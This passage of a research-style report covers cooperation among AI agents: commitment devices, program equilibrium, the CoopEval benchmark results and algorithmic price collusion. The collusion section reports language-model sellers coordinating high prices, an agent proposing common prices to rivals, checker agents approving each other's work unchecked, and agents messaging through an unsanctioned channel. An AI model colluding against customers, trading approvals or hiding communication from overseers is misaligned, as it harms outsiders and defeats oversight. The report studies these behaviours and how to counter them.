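| Agents answered directly | 41.8 |
| Each joined the group with the highest immediate payoff | 52.1 |
| Agents reasoned step by step | 58.4 |
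| Agents reasoned several times and took a majority vote | 62.7 |
| Agents followed a prompt written for this task | 73.2 |

The tailored prompt told agents to compare the skills in each group, look for gaps and overlaps, estimate how well each group would do, allow for the effort of coordinating and then state a preference. It also made their answers more consistent. When asked again, agents gave the same preference 86% of the time with the tailored prompt, compared with 64% when they answered directly. Guo and colleagues argue that stability depends more on this consistency than on good judgement, since an agent that always prefers the wrong group will also stay in it.

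The payoffs in the study suggest that many agents may have preferred the wrong group. A group's value is the average of its best scores in three skills, minus a coordination penalty that grows with the group's size. The members share this value equally. With the published skill scores, an agent gets between 0.51 and 0.57 working alone, at most 0.19 in a pair, and even less in a larger group. By this formula, the only stable outcome is for all six agents to work alone, and agents that picked the highest payoff should have reached it every time, not in 52.1% of trials. Yet in a trial that the paper describes as a success, one agent joined two others because its mathematical skill complemented their knowledge of facts. The study tested stability by asking the agents what they preferred, so the 73.2% measures how often agents were content with their groups, whether or not those groups were in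 their interest.

The experiment also differs from a social dilemma. An agent's payoff depended only on its own group, so no agent could benefit from the work of a group it hadn't joined, and agents didn't decide how much to contribute. The researchers also didn't check whether two or three agents would have preferred to leave together. A closer test would let agents decide whether to join before playing Game B, and see whether three accept 0.2 each while the fourth gets 1.2, or insist that all four take part.

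## Binding commitments: contracts, mediators and readable programs

If selfish players in Game B threaten to contribute nothing unless all four join, they won't carry out the threat. The threat would work if they had made it impossible to back down.

A commitment is a restriction on one's own later choice that others can see and that cannot be undone. Others only have to check that the commitment is real, whereas with a promise, which can be broken, they have to judge whether the speaker will want to keep it.

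To secure cooperation in a social dilemma, a player has to commit to a rule, such as doing whatever the other player does, rather than simply to cooperate. If player 1 in Game A commits simply to cooperate, player 2 defects and gets 1.5. If she commits to copying him, and he knows this before he chooses, he gets 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Both then cooperate, even if they play only one round and never play again.

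Such rules can become circular when both players adopt them. If both commit to "I cooperate if you do", they can either both cooperate or both defect without breaking their commitments. Contracts, mediators and readable programs avoid this problem in different ways.

### Contracts

Suppose the four players in Game B sign a contract under which anyone who keeps the unit pays a fine of 0.7, which is split among the others. Whatever the others do, keeping the unit gains a player 0.6 before the fine, so the fine leaves her 0.1 worse off than if she had contributed. All four therefore contribute, and nobody is fined. Any fine above 0.6 has this effect. Because the fine is automatic, it works at any δ, whereas a player who had to impose it at her own expense needed a δ of at least 0.25 to be willing to do so.

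The players must also want to sign. If the contract bound only those who signed, three players would sign and the fourth would stay out, as in the model of environmental treaties. A clause that cancels the contract unless all four sign gives the fourth player 0.6 if she signs and 0 if she doesn't. The clause makes the threat to cancel believable, as long as the other three can't draw up a new contract without her.

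### Mediators

A mediator is a third party that players can allow to act for them. Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz studied such mediators in 2009. In Game B, the mediator could announce that it will contribute for all four players if they all delegate to it, and otherwise contribute nothing for those who did. If the other three players delegate, a player gets 0.6 by delegating and at most 0 by acting alone.

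Delegating is also safe, because if any other player doesn't delegate, the mediator keeps the delegating player's unit for her, which is what she would have done anyway. But a player who opens with grim trigger loses 0.6 if the other three defect.

Larger groups can't gain by leaving either, since three players who left together could get only 0.2 each and a pair could get nothing. This mediator makes full cooperation safe from every coalition, while one-shot Game B has no such outcome without it.

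Under this plan, a single bad type reduces everyone's payoff to 0. The mediator could instead contribute whenever at least three players delegate, but then each player would prefer to be the one who stays out, because that player would get 1.2 instead of 0.6.

### Programs that read each other

In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program takes the other's text as input and then cooperates or defects. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2013) traces the idea to a 1988 paper by J. V. Howard and credits Tennenholtz (2004) with developing it formally.

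Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it and defects otherwise. If both players in Game A submit it, each gets 1. If only one player submits it, the other faces defection and gets at most 0. The program avoids circularity because it only compares the two texts and doesn't have to predict what either program will do.

The test is fragile. Two programmers who write the same rule with different variable names will produce programs that defect against each other, so the players have to agree on the exact text beforehand.

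*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies that response. When two of these programs meet, each simulates the other, which starts a chain of nested simulations. At every level, there is a chance ε that the program cooperates without simulating further, which ends the chain. Each level copies the one below, so both programs are certain to cooperate.

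A program that always defects gets 1.5 with probability ε and 0 otherwise. Its average of 1.5ε is no more than the 1 it would get by cooperating, provided that ε is at most 2/3. More generally, a program that cooperates with probability q gets

1.5ε + (1 − 1.5ε)q,

which increases with q when ε is below 2/3. No program can then do better than one that always cooperates.

Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. In Game A the correspondence is exact. The chain of simulations continues with probability 1 − ε, just as a repeated game continues with probability δ. The requirement that ε be at most 2/3 therefore matches the grim-trigger condition that δ be at least 1/3. The program in effect plays the repeated game inside a single round. The simulations take computing time, a drawback that the forum post *A failed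 solution to open-source game theory* mentions. At ε = 0.05, the chain averages 20 levels.

Programs can also look for proofs about each other. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a program by Andrew Critch and colleagues that cooperates if it finds a proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two copies of this program cooperate if the permitted length is large enough, even though each needs a proof about what the other will prove.

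The reasoning uses a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. If a proof system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement. Here, the statement is that both programs cooperate. If it had a short enough proof, both programs would find one and cooperate, which would make the statement true. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length then implies that the statement does have such a proof.

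*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that programs that simulate the other player's program also cooperate with programs that rely on proofs about it, so the players don't have to agree on a method. Such proofs may be infeasible, though, if the other program is a large neural network.

Simulation gets harder in larger groups. Suppose each program in Game B simulates the other three and contributes if they all do. This deters a constant defector only if ε is at most 1/2. But each program can start three more, so the simulations are certain to end only if ε is at least 2/3. In this game, a program can avoid this conflict by simulating one other player, chosen at random, which deters defection if ε is at most 1/4. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) develops a more general solution, in which the programs use shared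 random numbers to decide when to stop.

### The commitment folk theorem

Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) prove in *A Commitment Folk Theorem* that two players can use conditional commitments to reach any pair of payoffs that they could produce together and that gives each at least their floor. A single commitment game has an equilibrium for every such pair, even though both players remain free not to commit. The ordinary folk theorem reaches nearly the same outcomes but needs very patient players, while the commitment game needs only one round.

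The theorem also covers the same unfair outcomes, such as 4/3 for player 1 and 0 for player 2 in Game A. Universal defection is still an equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues point out that any equilibrium of the original game remains one when players submit programs, because they can submit programs that ignore their input. Similarly, no player gains by being the only one to delegate to a mediator or sign a contract.

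Players may also have private information, such as how much they could get without an agreement. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* adds devices that disclose this information only in certain circumstances. It gives conditions under which players can then reach efficient outcomes without a mediator.

### Races to commit

The unfair equilibria matter most when one player can commit before the other. Suppose player 1 in Game A commits to cooperate with 40% probability if player 2 cooperates, and to defect if he doesn't. Player 2 then gets 0.1 on average by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so he cooperates, and player 1 gets 1.3 on average.

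Each player would like to be the one who does this. If both make this demand before seeing the other's, neither demand is met and both defect. The table shows a player's payoff when each either makes this demand or accepts any terms better than nothing.

| | Other demands | Other accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Demand** | 0 | 1.3 |
| **Accept** | 0.1 | 1 |

This is a game of chicken. In one equilibrium player 1 demands and player 2 accepts, and in another the roles are reversed. If nothing determines who should give way, there is also an equilibrium in which each player demands with 75% probability. The two players then both defect 56% of the time, and the average payoff is 0.325, about a third of the payoff from mutual cooperation. Daniel Kokotajlo called this the "commitment races problem" in 2019.

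A player can protect herself by committing to reject unequal terms, but only if the other player learns of the commitment before he makes his demand. Both players therefore have a reason to act first. Contracts that take effect only when everyone has signed avoid this race, but they don't settle who writes them.

### Who sets the terms

Tewolde and colleagues note that in a model of contracts by Andreas Haupt and colleagues (2024), players can avoid wasteful outcomes but may divide the gains very unequally. Suppose player 1 in Game B proposes a contract that the others can only accept or reject, and everyone gets 0 without it. The contract can require everyone to contribute and each of the others to transfer almost 0.6 to her. The group then earns its maximum total of 2.4, but she gets nearly all of it and the others get almost nothing.

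Letting each player make binding offers separately doesn't solve the problem. Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie (2005) studied players who can commit to payments without anyone else's consent. In a prisoner's dilemma with a larger temptation than Game A's (G is 1 and L is still 0.5), each player could commit to pay the other 1.1 for cooperating. Both would then want to cooperate, the payments would cancel out, and each would get 1.

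But player 1 can do better with a different offer. She commits to pay 1.2 to player 2 if she cooperates, which more than cancels his payment to her and leaves her wanting to defect. She also offers him 0.6 for cooperating while she defects, which is enough to cover his loss of 0.5. She then gets 2 − 0.6 = 1.4, and he gets 0.1. He would want to do the same to her, so the original offers are not an equilibrium. In Game A, where G and L are equal, this change at best leaves a player's payoff the same.

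### Someone has to enforce the commitment

A contract needs someone to see who contributed and collect the fines. A mediator has to follow its published plan, and players in a program game must know that the program they read is the one that will run. If a player can show one program and run another, the text is only cheap talk. The players in Game B could each pay up to 0.6 per round for reliable enforcement, but an enforcer with its own interests might take a bribe.

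A program that can tell a simulation from the real game can also exploit Oesterheld's program by cooperating in the simulation and defecting in the real game. Oesterheld's program would copy the simulated cooperation, and the defecting player would get a payoff of 1.5.

In practice, agents may learn only a little about each other, perhaps by asking test questions or by knowing which company built the other. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a probability distribution over what the other might be. If the distribution gives no information about the other program, the game is the same as the original one. In their simulations of the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency increased both the cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain and the cooperation that emerged when successful programs spread.

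### CoopEval

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde and colleagues compared commitment with repetition and reputation, using the same language models in a prisoner's dilemma and three other games. In a public goods game, each unit contributed returned 0.5 to each of three players. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers named prices from 2 to 5, and the seller with the lower price gained at the other's expense. In a trust game, an investor decided whether to entrust more money to a partner, who decided at the same time whether to share the returns.

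The six models, all since superseded, were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The prompts told each agent to maximise its own points and gave the actions neutral names. Every combination of models played three times, for more than 50,000 decisions in total.

In the games with repetition or reputation, δ was 0.8 and agents saw the last three rounds. In the simpler form of reputation, agents saw a partner's recent games, and in the fuller form they also saw how that partner's earlier partners had behaved. In the mediation and contract games, each agent proposed a mediator or contract, and the group chose one by approval voting. A contract took effect only if everyone then signed it.

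The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 is the payoff from universal defection and 1 is the payoff from full cooperation. We converted the published averages for the single games to this scale. The last column gives the payoff after simulated selection.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust | All four | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
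| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, simpler | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller form of reputation, so they did not expect such large differences between these mechanisms. The differences probably arise in part because the mechanisms require different amounts of trust. Under repetition, cooperating is worthwhile only if the partner will respond in kind. Under a well-designed contract, cooperating is the best choice whatever the others do, and 94% of the contracts that agents proposed for the public goods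 game achieved at least a weak form of this. The gap between contracts and repetition is also widest in that game, where a cooperator has to trust two partners instead of one.

The vote also helped, because one good proposal for a mediator or contract can serve the whole group, whereas under repetition every agent has to find a good strategy of its own. In most of the games, at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70% to 90% of the time. Mediation did worse than contracts mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate, even to a good mediator.

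Reputation did worst, partly because many agents defected before anyone had a record. In the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, all models except the two Geminis defected at this stage 50% to 100% of the time. Agents also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history, which removes much of the reason to build a good record.

The fuller records seem to have made things worse, although the theorem depends on them. The evidence is weak, because results were better with the fuller records in two of the five combinations of settings that Tewolde and colleagues tried in the prisoner's dilemma.

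Contracts also made payoffs less equal. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than full cooperation would have given it, because others transferred some of their payoffs to it. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point that everyone gets if nobody contributes. A single bad contract could explain that result, since there were only three repetitions and the standard error was 0.62, but the result still shows that signing is not always safe.

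The ranking was different in a stag hunt. Agents averaged 3.67 out of 5 with no mechanism, 4.33 with contracts and 4.96 with the simpler form of reputation. Contracts may be needlessly complicated when agents have no temptation to defect.

For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population that starts with equal shares of the six models. In each of 1,000 steps, models with higher payoffs gain a larger share. With no mechanism, GPT-4o, which still cooperated about half the time in most of the games, dies out and the average falls to 0.02. With repetition, mediation or contracts, models that cooperate well with one another do best and take over. Under mediation, for example, GPT-4o averaged 0.24, while both versions of Gemini averaged more than 0.85.

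No agent learned anything, so the rise to about 1 reflects a change in the mix of models. It also depends on which models were available. The simulation didn't include an agent built to exploit the others, so it doesn't show that cooperation would survive one. No figure could be calculated for reputation because partners changed every round, which left no fixed match-ups to use.

### Language models that read each other's programs

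*CoopEval* did not include program games, but Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) studied them in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*. They first tested whether language models could understand a strategy from its code. They gave the models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each one would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, or 84% after the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless ones. Models made more mistakes on programs that act at random.

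Such accuracy would be enough to sustain cooperation in Game A. Suppose two agents cooperate only with programs they judge to be cooperative, and each judgement is wrong 12% of the time. Against one of these agents, an agent with a cooperative program averages 0.88, and an agent whose program always defects averages 0.18. Cooperation remains the better choice up to an error rate of 40%. But nobody wrote the 239 programs to mislead a reader, and a player who wants to be mistaken for a cooperator would write a misleading program.

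Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had pairs of Kimi-K2 agents write programs that played against each other. A match had ten stages. At each stage, both agents wrote a program to play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma or a coin-collecting game. They could first study the other's previous program, and the new programs could read each other's code while they ran. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception and some to deceive where it helped.

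The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. In a simulation of selection like the one in *CoopEval*, the pure payoff-maximisers took over in the coin game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive type, depending on its starting mix of agents.

These results provide little evidence about program equilibrium, because the programs examined their opponents' code much less after the first stage. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents switched to simple variants of tit for tat, which respond only to past moves. Each program played ten rounds, so agents could rely on repetition instead of reading code. In a one-round game, any cooperation would have to come from what the programs can tell about each other.

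## Collusion: cooperation at the expense of outsiders

Collusion is cooperation among some agents at the expense of parties outside the group. For example, when sellers cooperate to keep prices high, their customers pay more. Anything that helps agents cooperate can also help them collude, including repeated interaction, punishment, communication and contracts.

### A cartel of two

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, model two sellers whose sales fall with their own price and rise with the other's. To put numbers on this, suppose each unit costs 1 to make and a seller's sales per round are

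7 − 2 × (her own price) + (her rival's price).

If the sellers meet only once, both charge 3 in equilibrium, but their joint profit is highest when both charge 4. The table shows a seller's profit for these two prices.

| | Other charges 4 | Other charges 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Charge 4** | 9 | 6 |
| **Charge 3** | 10 | 8 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which charging 4 is cooperation and undercutting is defection. On the scale used for Game A, G is 1 and L is 2. Grim trigger therefore sustains the high price when δ is at least 0.5, or at least 0.53 if a cheat can cut to the most profitable price, 3.25. Cooperation is risk dominant only when δ is at least 0.75, because a seller who keeps her price high while the other cuts loses a lot.

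The sellers together gain 2 a round by colluding. Their customers buy six units instead of eight and pay 1 more for each of the six. They also lose 1 in total on the two units they no longer buy, so collusion leaves them 7 worse off. In Game B, full cooperation creates 2.4 for the group, and nobody outside it loses anything.

### What makes collusion harder

Collusion works only if both sellers are patient enough. If one has a δ of 0.4, she will undercut no matter how patient the other is, so the other has no reason to keep her price high.

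Collusion is also harder with more sellers. Suppose N sellers offer identical goods and split the monopoly profit equally. A seller who slightly undercuts the others wins all the customers and takes almost the whole profit once, then gets nothing once the price collapses. Colluding is at least as profitable as undercutting when δ is at least 1 − 1/N, which is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.67 for three and 0.8 for five.

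These thresholds apply when everyone sees every price. In George Stigler's 1964 model of secret price cuts, firms cannot see their rivals' prices or sales. Price wars may then break out even if no cartel member cheats, as in Green and Porter's model.

Talk can help with this, even though nobody can verify what the sellers say. *On Tacit versus Explicit Collusion* (Awaya and Krishna, 2014; final version 2016) studies sellers who report their sales to one another. When all of them keep to the agreed price, their sales rise and fall together, so honest reports usually match. If a seller secretly cuts her price, her sales track her rival's less closely, and she no longer knows which false report would match.

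For example, suppose the two sellers above face noisy demand but average profits are the same as before. If both charge 4, each has high sales in half the rounds and low sales in the rest, and their sales match in 90% of rounds. If one secretly cuts her price, the other has low sales 70% of the time, whatever the cheat's own sales are. The cheat's best report is then "low", which matches only 70% of the time. If a mismatch ends collusion for good, a price cut raises the risk of it ending from 10% to 30%, which is enough to deter the cut when δ is at least 0.93.

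Without reports, a seller could start a price war whenever her own sales were low. But that would end collusion after two rounds on average even if nobody cheated. Collusion would then be worth so little that a cheater would lose at most 0.4 from the extra 20% risk of ending it, while the best price cut gains 1.125, so the threat wouldn't deter cheating at any δ. Awaya and Krishna prove more generally that, for a fixed discount factor and under certain conditions, firms that talk can earn close to the monopoly profit, while firms that don't talk fall clearly short of it in every equilibrium.

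Sales reports can also make price wars less necessary because, according to *Facilitating collusion by exchanging non-verifiable sales reports*, they let firms shift market shares between themselves after unexpected swings in sales. The cartel that fixed the price of lysine, an animal feed additive, in the early 1990s had a similar arrangement. Members reported their sales volumes to Ajinomoto, one of the firms, which compiled a monthly scorecard. A member that had sold more than its quota had to buy output from those that had sold less. Those members received the payment, so they had no reason to waive it.

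Antitrust law treats explicit collusion, in which firms communicate, very differently from tacit collusion, in which they don't. Awaya and Krishna point out that the theory of repeated games normally makes no such distinction. The law also allows firms to exchange aggregate sales figures. The reasoning, according to Awaya and Krishna (2020) in *Information exchange in cartels*, is that collusion is difficult if firms can't identify who cut the price. But firms can start a price war without knowing who cut the price, so restricting them to aggregate figures is least reassuring as a safeguard in small markets, where punishing the whole group works best.

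### Did pricing programs learn to threaten?

Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020) showed that simple programs can reach high prices without communicating. The programs used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of the estimated profit from each action in each situation and updates it by trial and error. In each round, two such programs chose among 15 prices based only on the previous round's prices. After long training, they charged well above the one-shot equilibrium price. When the researchers forced one program to undercut for one round, the other cut its price too, and both then returned to the high price. Calvano and colleagues interpreted this as a learned scheme of reward and punishment.

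*Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes how economists distinguish genuine collusion, in which a scheme of reward and punishment sustains high prices, from spurious collusion, in which the programs have merely failed to discover that undercutting would be profitable. Joseph Harrington's definition of collusion, quoted in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024), also requires reward and punishment. Others reply that high prices harm customers whatever strategies produce them. The distinction still helps predict what happens next, because a seller that optimises better would end spurious collusion by undercutting but would have no reason to end genuine collusion.

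*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of algorithms, then switched learning off to examine their strategies. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, their prices averaged 0.67. The pairs reacted to a forced price cut much as Calvano and colleagues had found, and the cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs.

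Other tests were much less favourable to the idea of a threat:

- When the researchers forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level, the other usually cut its price, just as it did after an undercut.
- When they paired the programs with a grim-trigger opponent that started at the high price, 77% undercut it within four rounds and so brought on permanent punishment.
- When they matched programs from different training runs, the average fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

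The return to high prices is also weaker evidence than it seems. There are only 225 possible pairs of previous prices, so two programs with fixed strategies must eventually repeat the same sequence of prices. In 914 of the pairs of programs, every starting point led to the same price or cycle of prices, so play returned there after any disturbance. Even programs with random tables returned to their earlier price in 70% of trials, compared with 99% for trained programs.

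Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then calculated each program's best response to its partner. Switching to it raised a program's profits by 17.5% on average, or by 10.4% in five pairs trained more like the originals. This is compatible with the finding that a single price cut is unprofitable. A program loses if it cuts its price once and returns to its old strategy, but it gains if it sets all its later prices to take account of the partner's reactions. The partner's reaction therefore discourages the simplest kind of cheating, but collusion lasts mainly because the programs never try more profitable kinds.

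*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) offers some evidence against this critique. High profits and reactions that look like reward and punishment persisted even when the learning settings changed by more than a factor of ten. This makes slow learning a less convincing explanation of the high prices, but a reaction that looks like punishment doesn't establish that cheating is unprofitable. The critique covers only table-based Q-learning in one simulated market, and *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* notes that there is no evidence that real sellers widely use Q-learning.

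High prices can arise without threats. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested seven standard learning algorithms in a market with identical goods. One, called UCB, tends to choose prices that might turn out to be profitable and ignores the rival's price, so it has no rule for punishing a price cut. Yet two UCB sellers were still charging prices 93% of the way from cost to the price ceiling after 10 million rounds. Most of the other algorithms ended up near the competitive price.

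### Language models as sellers

Q-learning programs need long training, which limits their practical use. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, replaced them with GPT-4 in almost the same market. Each agent saw 100 rounds of past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. The agents couldn't exchange messages, and the prompts didn't mention collusion or retaliation.

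Within 300 rounds, prices were well above the competitive level. A prompt that repeated the importance of long-run profit led to near-monopoly profits. A prompt that mentioned that lower prices usually bring more sales led to lower prices, though still above the competitive level. In a 2026 revision, Fish and colleagues report that the results also hold for GPT-5.2.

To test whether fear of price wars kept prices up, the researchers went back to earlier points in the games and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's next price rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. Each replacement also erased the agent's other notes, but that can't explain why the two kinds of sentence had opposite effects.

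The evidence that the agents punished price cuts is weaker. With the first prompt, a change of 1 in the rival's price went with a change of about 0.10 in the agent's own price in the next round. About half of any change carried over to the following round, so the total response was roughly 0.2. Near the monopoly price, a seller gains as much from a small cut of her own as she loses from an equal cut by her rival, so the total response would have to be about 1 to deter a small cut. The agents may punish large cuts more severely than this average suggests. If they don't, they seem to have feared a price war that their rivals would not have started.

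Keppo and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 to study what weakens collusion between language models. They set an agent's patience by telling it how far ahead to maximise profit. The table shows how far prices rose above the competitive level.

| Sellers | Increase (%) |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22 |
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0 |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10 |
| Two agents with unequal access to price data | 7 |
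| One patient agent and one Q-learning program | 2 to 8 |
| Two patient agents of different sizes | 21 |
| Three patient agents | 36 |
| Four patient agents | 11 |
| Five patient agents | 3 |

Most of these results fit the theory, although three sellers raised prices more than two did. The 10% in the third row is not necessarily collusion. In our example, if one seller charges 4, a short-sighted rival does best to charge 3.25, above the competitive price of 3. A seller that keeps its price high can therefore lead its rival to charge more too, without any threat or agreement.

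How a firm sets up its agent also affects prices. Bichler and colleagues found that agents kept prices high, even for identical goods, when they chose a price every round and saw the full history, including the rival's prices. Prices fell towards the competitive level when agents saw summaries of their own profits and chose only occasionally, by giving a probability for each price. The set-ups differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the price difference comes from hiding the rival's prices.

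Besides charging high prices, agents can collude by dividing markets between them, as agents that sold several products did in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024). Agents that can communicate may also use messages to collude. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) recounts a test by the company Andon Labs in which Claude Opus 4.6 ran a simulated business, proposed common prices to its rivals and later noted that the coordination had worked.

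### Numbers and hidden channels

Banning ordinary messages may not prevent collusion if agents can communicate in other ways. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) let pairs of GPT-4o agents exchange only sequences of ten numbers before choosing an action. When the prompt told agents to use the numbers to communicate, they mostly used a few values. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, 0 and 1 made up 82% of the decimal numbers they sent. When the prompt asked for numbers without giving a purpose, the sequences were close to random.

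An agent may send numbers in a pattern that the other agent doesn't understand. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, pairs that included a selfish agent cooperated more when they could use ordinary language, but numbers helped little. The agents also used numbers systematically only when told to, so the experiment provides little evidence that models develop codes on their own.

Collusion can also undermine oversight. In *PROVE* (2026), paired agents that were supposed to check each other's work began approving it without checking. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) found that such collusion outlasted the incentive that produced it. In July 2026, many agents at OpenAI communicated through an unsanctioned channel, which is evidence that designers cannot assume they see every message.

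### Allowing one kind of cooperation and not the other

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes collusion as agents cooperating in an undesired manner. The two sellers face the same kind of dilemma as the players of Game A, so a designer can't tell from the payoffs inside the group whether cooperation is desired, and has to know who else is affected.

Many measures that hinder collusion also hinder useful cooperation. Sellers can't easily punish a price cut if they can't see one another's past prices, but hiding contributions within a team also stops its members from punishing free riders. Customers also need to see prices to choose the cheapest seller. A platform could show them current prices without giving sellers' agents a long record of their rivals' prices, although a seller could build one by checking every day.

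Changing agents' partners creates a similar conflict. It broke up the collusion between Q-learning programs, at least until they had time to learn again, but useful cooperation often depends on lasting relationships. Mixing different kinds of agents can help keep a market competitive, but the stag hunts described earlier suggest that a team coordinates better if its members are similar. If some agents only compete and others only work together, the designer can manage these conflicts by keeping rivals numerous, varied and poorly informed about one another, and doing the opposite for teammates.

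Contracts offer a more direct way to separate the two, because an enforcer that reads a contract can refuse to enforce it if it harms outsiders, just as courts refuse to enforce price-fixing agreements. The enforcer could uphold the fine for keeping the unit in Game B and reject a fine for charging less than 4. This works only if the enforcer can recognise the harm and doesn't share in the profits. Refusing enforcement also doesn't stop sellers who are patient enough to collude without a contract.

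Outsiders can also pay a member to betray the group. At δ = 0.8, each seller in our example expects to gain 5 from continued collusion, or 2.125 from making the best possible price cut and then facing permanent competition. A reward of more than 2.875 for proof of the agreement would therefore make betrayal more profitable, provided that the sellers can't take turns collecting it. The customers, who lose 7 every round, could easily afford that. In Game B, nobody outside the group would benefit from paying for a betrayal, so a reward funded by the victims targets harmful cooperation in particular. But agents that reached high prices without exchanging a message may have no agreement to report.

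The conflict is hardest to avoid when agents both work together and check one another. To do the work well, they need to share information and trust each other, but that trust makes their checks less useful. If the checkers instead have no stake in the result and no continuing relationship with the agents they check, they have no incentive to trade approvals, but they also know less about the work.

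## Whether language-model agents respond to incentives as the theory assumes

Giving checkers no stake in the result only helps if they respond to incentives. The theorems assume that all players do. They also assume that each player has fixed payoffs, discounts future rounds at a constant rate, remembers the past, reasons ahead and makes mistakes independently of the others. A language-model agent isn't guaranteed to have any of these properties, so they have to come from how people build and use it.

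| The theory assumes | Nearest counterpart in a deployed agent | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stable payoffs | The objective in the user's or developer's prompt | The prompt states no goal, or a new version of the model treats the same goal differently |
| Patience (δ) | The chance of meeting the same agents again, or others who know the agent's record | The agent doesn't know this chance or ignores it |
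| Memory | The context and notes the agent keeps between tasks | Records are incomplete, or old lessons don't fit the new task |
| Foresight | Reasoning before each action | The agent works out the best action and then does something else |
| Independent errors | Differences between models, prompts and random choices | Copies of one model make the same mistake |

### Patience

Theory predicts more cooperation as δ rises, and experienced human players do cooperate more. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that, with Game A's payoffs, these players cooperate in the first round 20% of the time when δ is about 0.1 and 81% of the time when it is about 0.9.

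Tewolde and colleagues varied δ in their prisoner's dilemma. The table shows average payoffs, scaled so that 0 is universal defection and 1 is full cooperation.

| δ | Repetition | Reputation, simpler form |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.84 | 0.32 |

Behavior in repeated play barely changed with δ, as Pal, Mallela and colleagues had also found in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (2026). Reputation worked worse as δ rose, although the theory predicts that it should work better.

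However, this is a weak test of the theory. In this version of the game, G and L are both 1, so cooperation is an equilibrium from δ = 0.5 and risk dominant from δ = 0.67, and all three values of δ are above both thresholds. Cooperation should still increase somewhat as δ rises, because the minimum trust in a partner needed to make cooperation worth the risk falls from 0.43 to 0.11, but the sharpest change should come at lower values of δ.

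Longer games may explain part of the fall in cooperation under reputation. Agents cooperated most readily with partners who had no history, and no one has a history in the first round. That round makes up 30% of all rounds at δ = 0.7 but only 10% at δ = 0.9.

Models reacted more strongly to δ in experiments that covered a wider range of values. In the gossip game of Zhu and colleagues, most models, especially the reasoning models, cooperated more as δ rose from 0.1 to 0.5 and then to 0.99.

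*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) found that Google's and OpenAI's models reacted in opposite ways when a repeated prisoner's dilemma was likely to end sooner. When the game had a 75% chance of ending after each round, Google's Gemini defected unconditionally. OpenAI's model became more forgiving. After defecting against a cooperator, it returned to cooperation 56% of the time, up from 33% in longer games.

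### A known last round

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in 38 games. Some were ten-round games such as the prisoner's dilemma, and the prompt stated the number of rounds. The table shows how often players cooperated, in per cent.

| Player | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99–100 | 57 |
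| Gemini 3 Pro | 87 | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | Under 3 | Under 3 |
| People in similar experiments | – | 10–20 |

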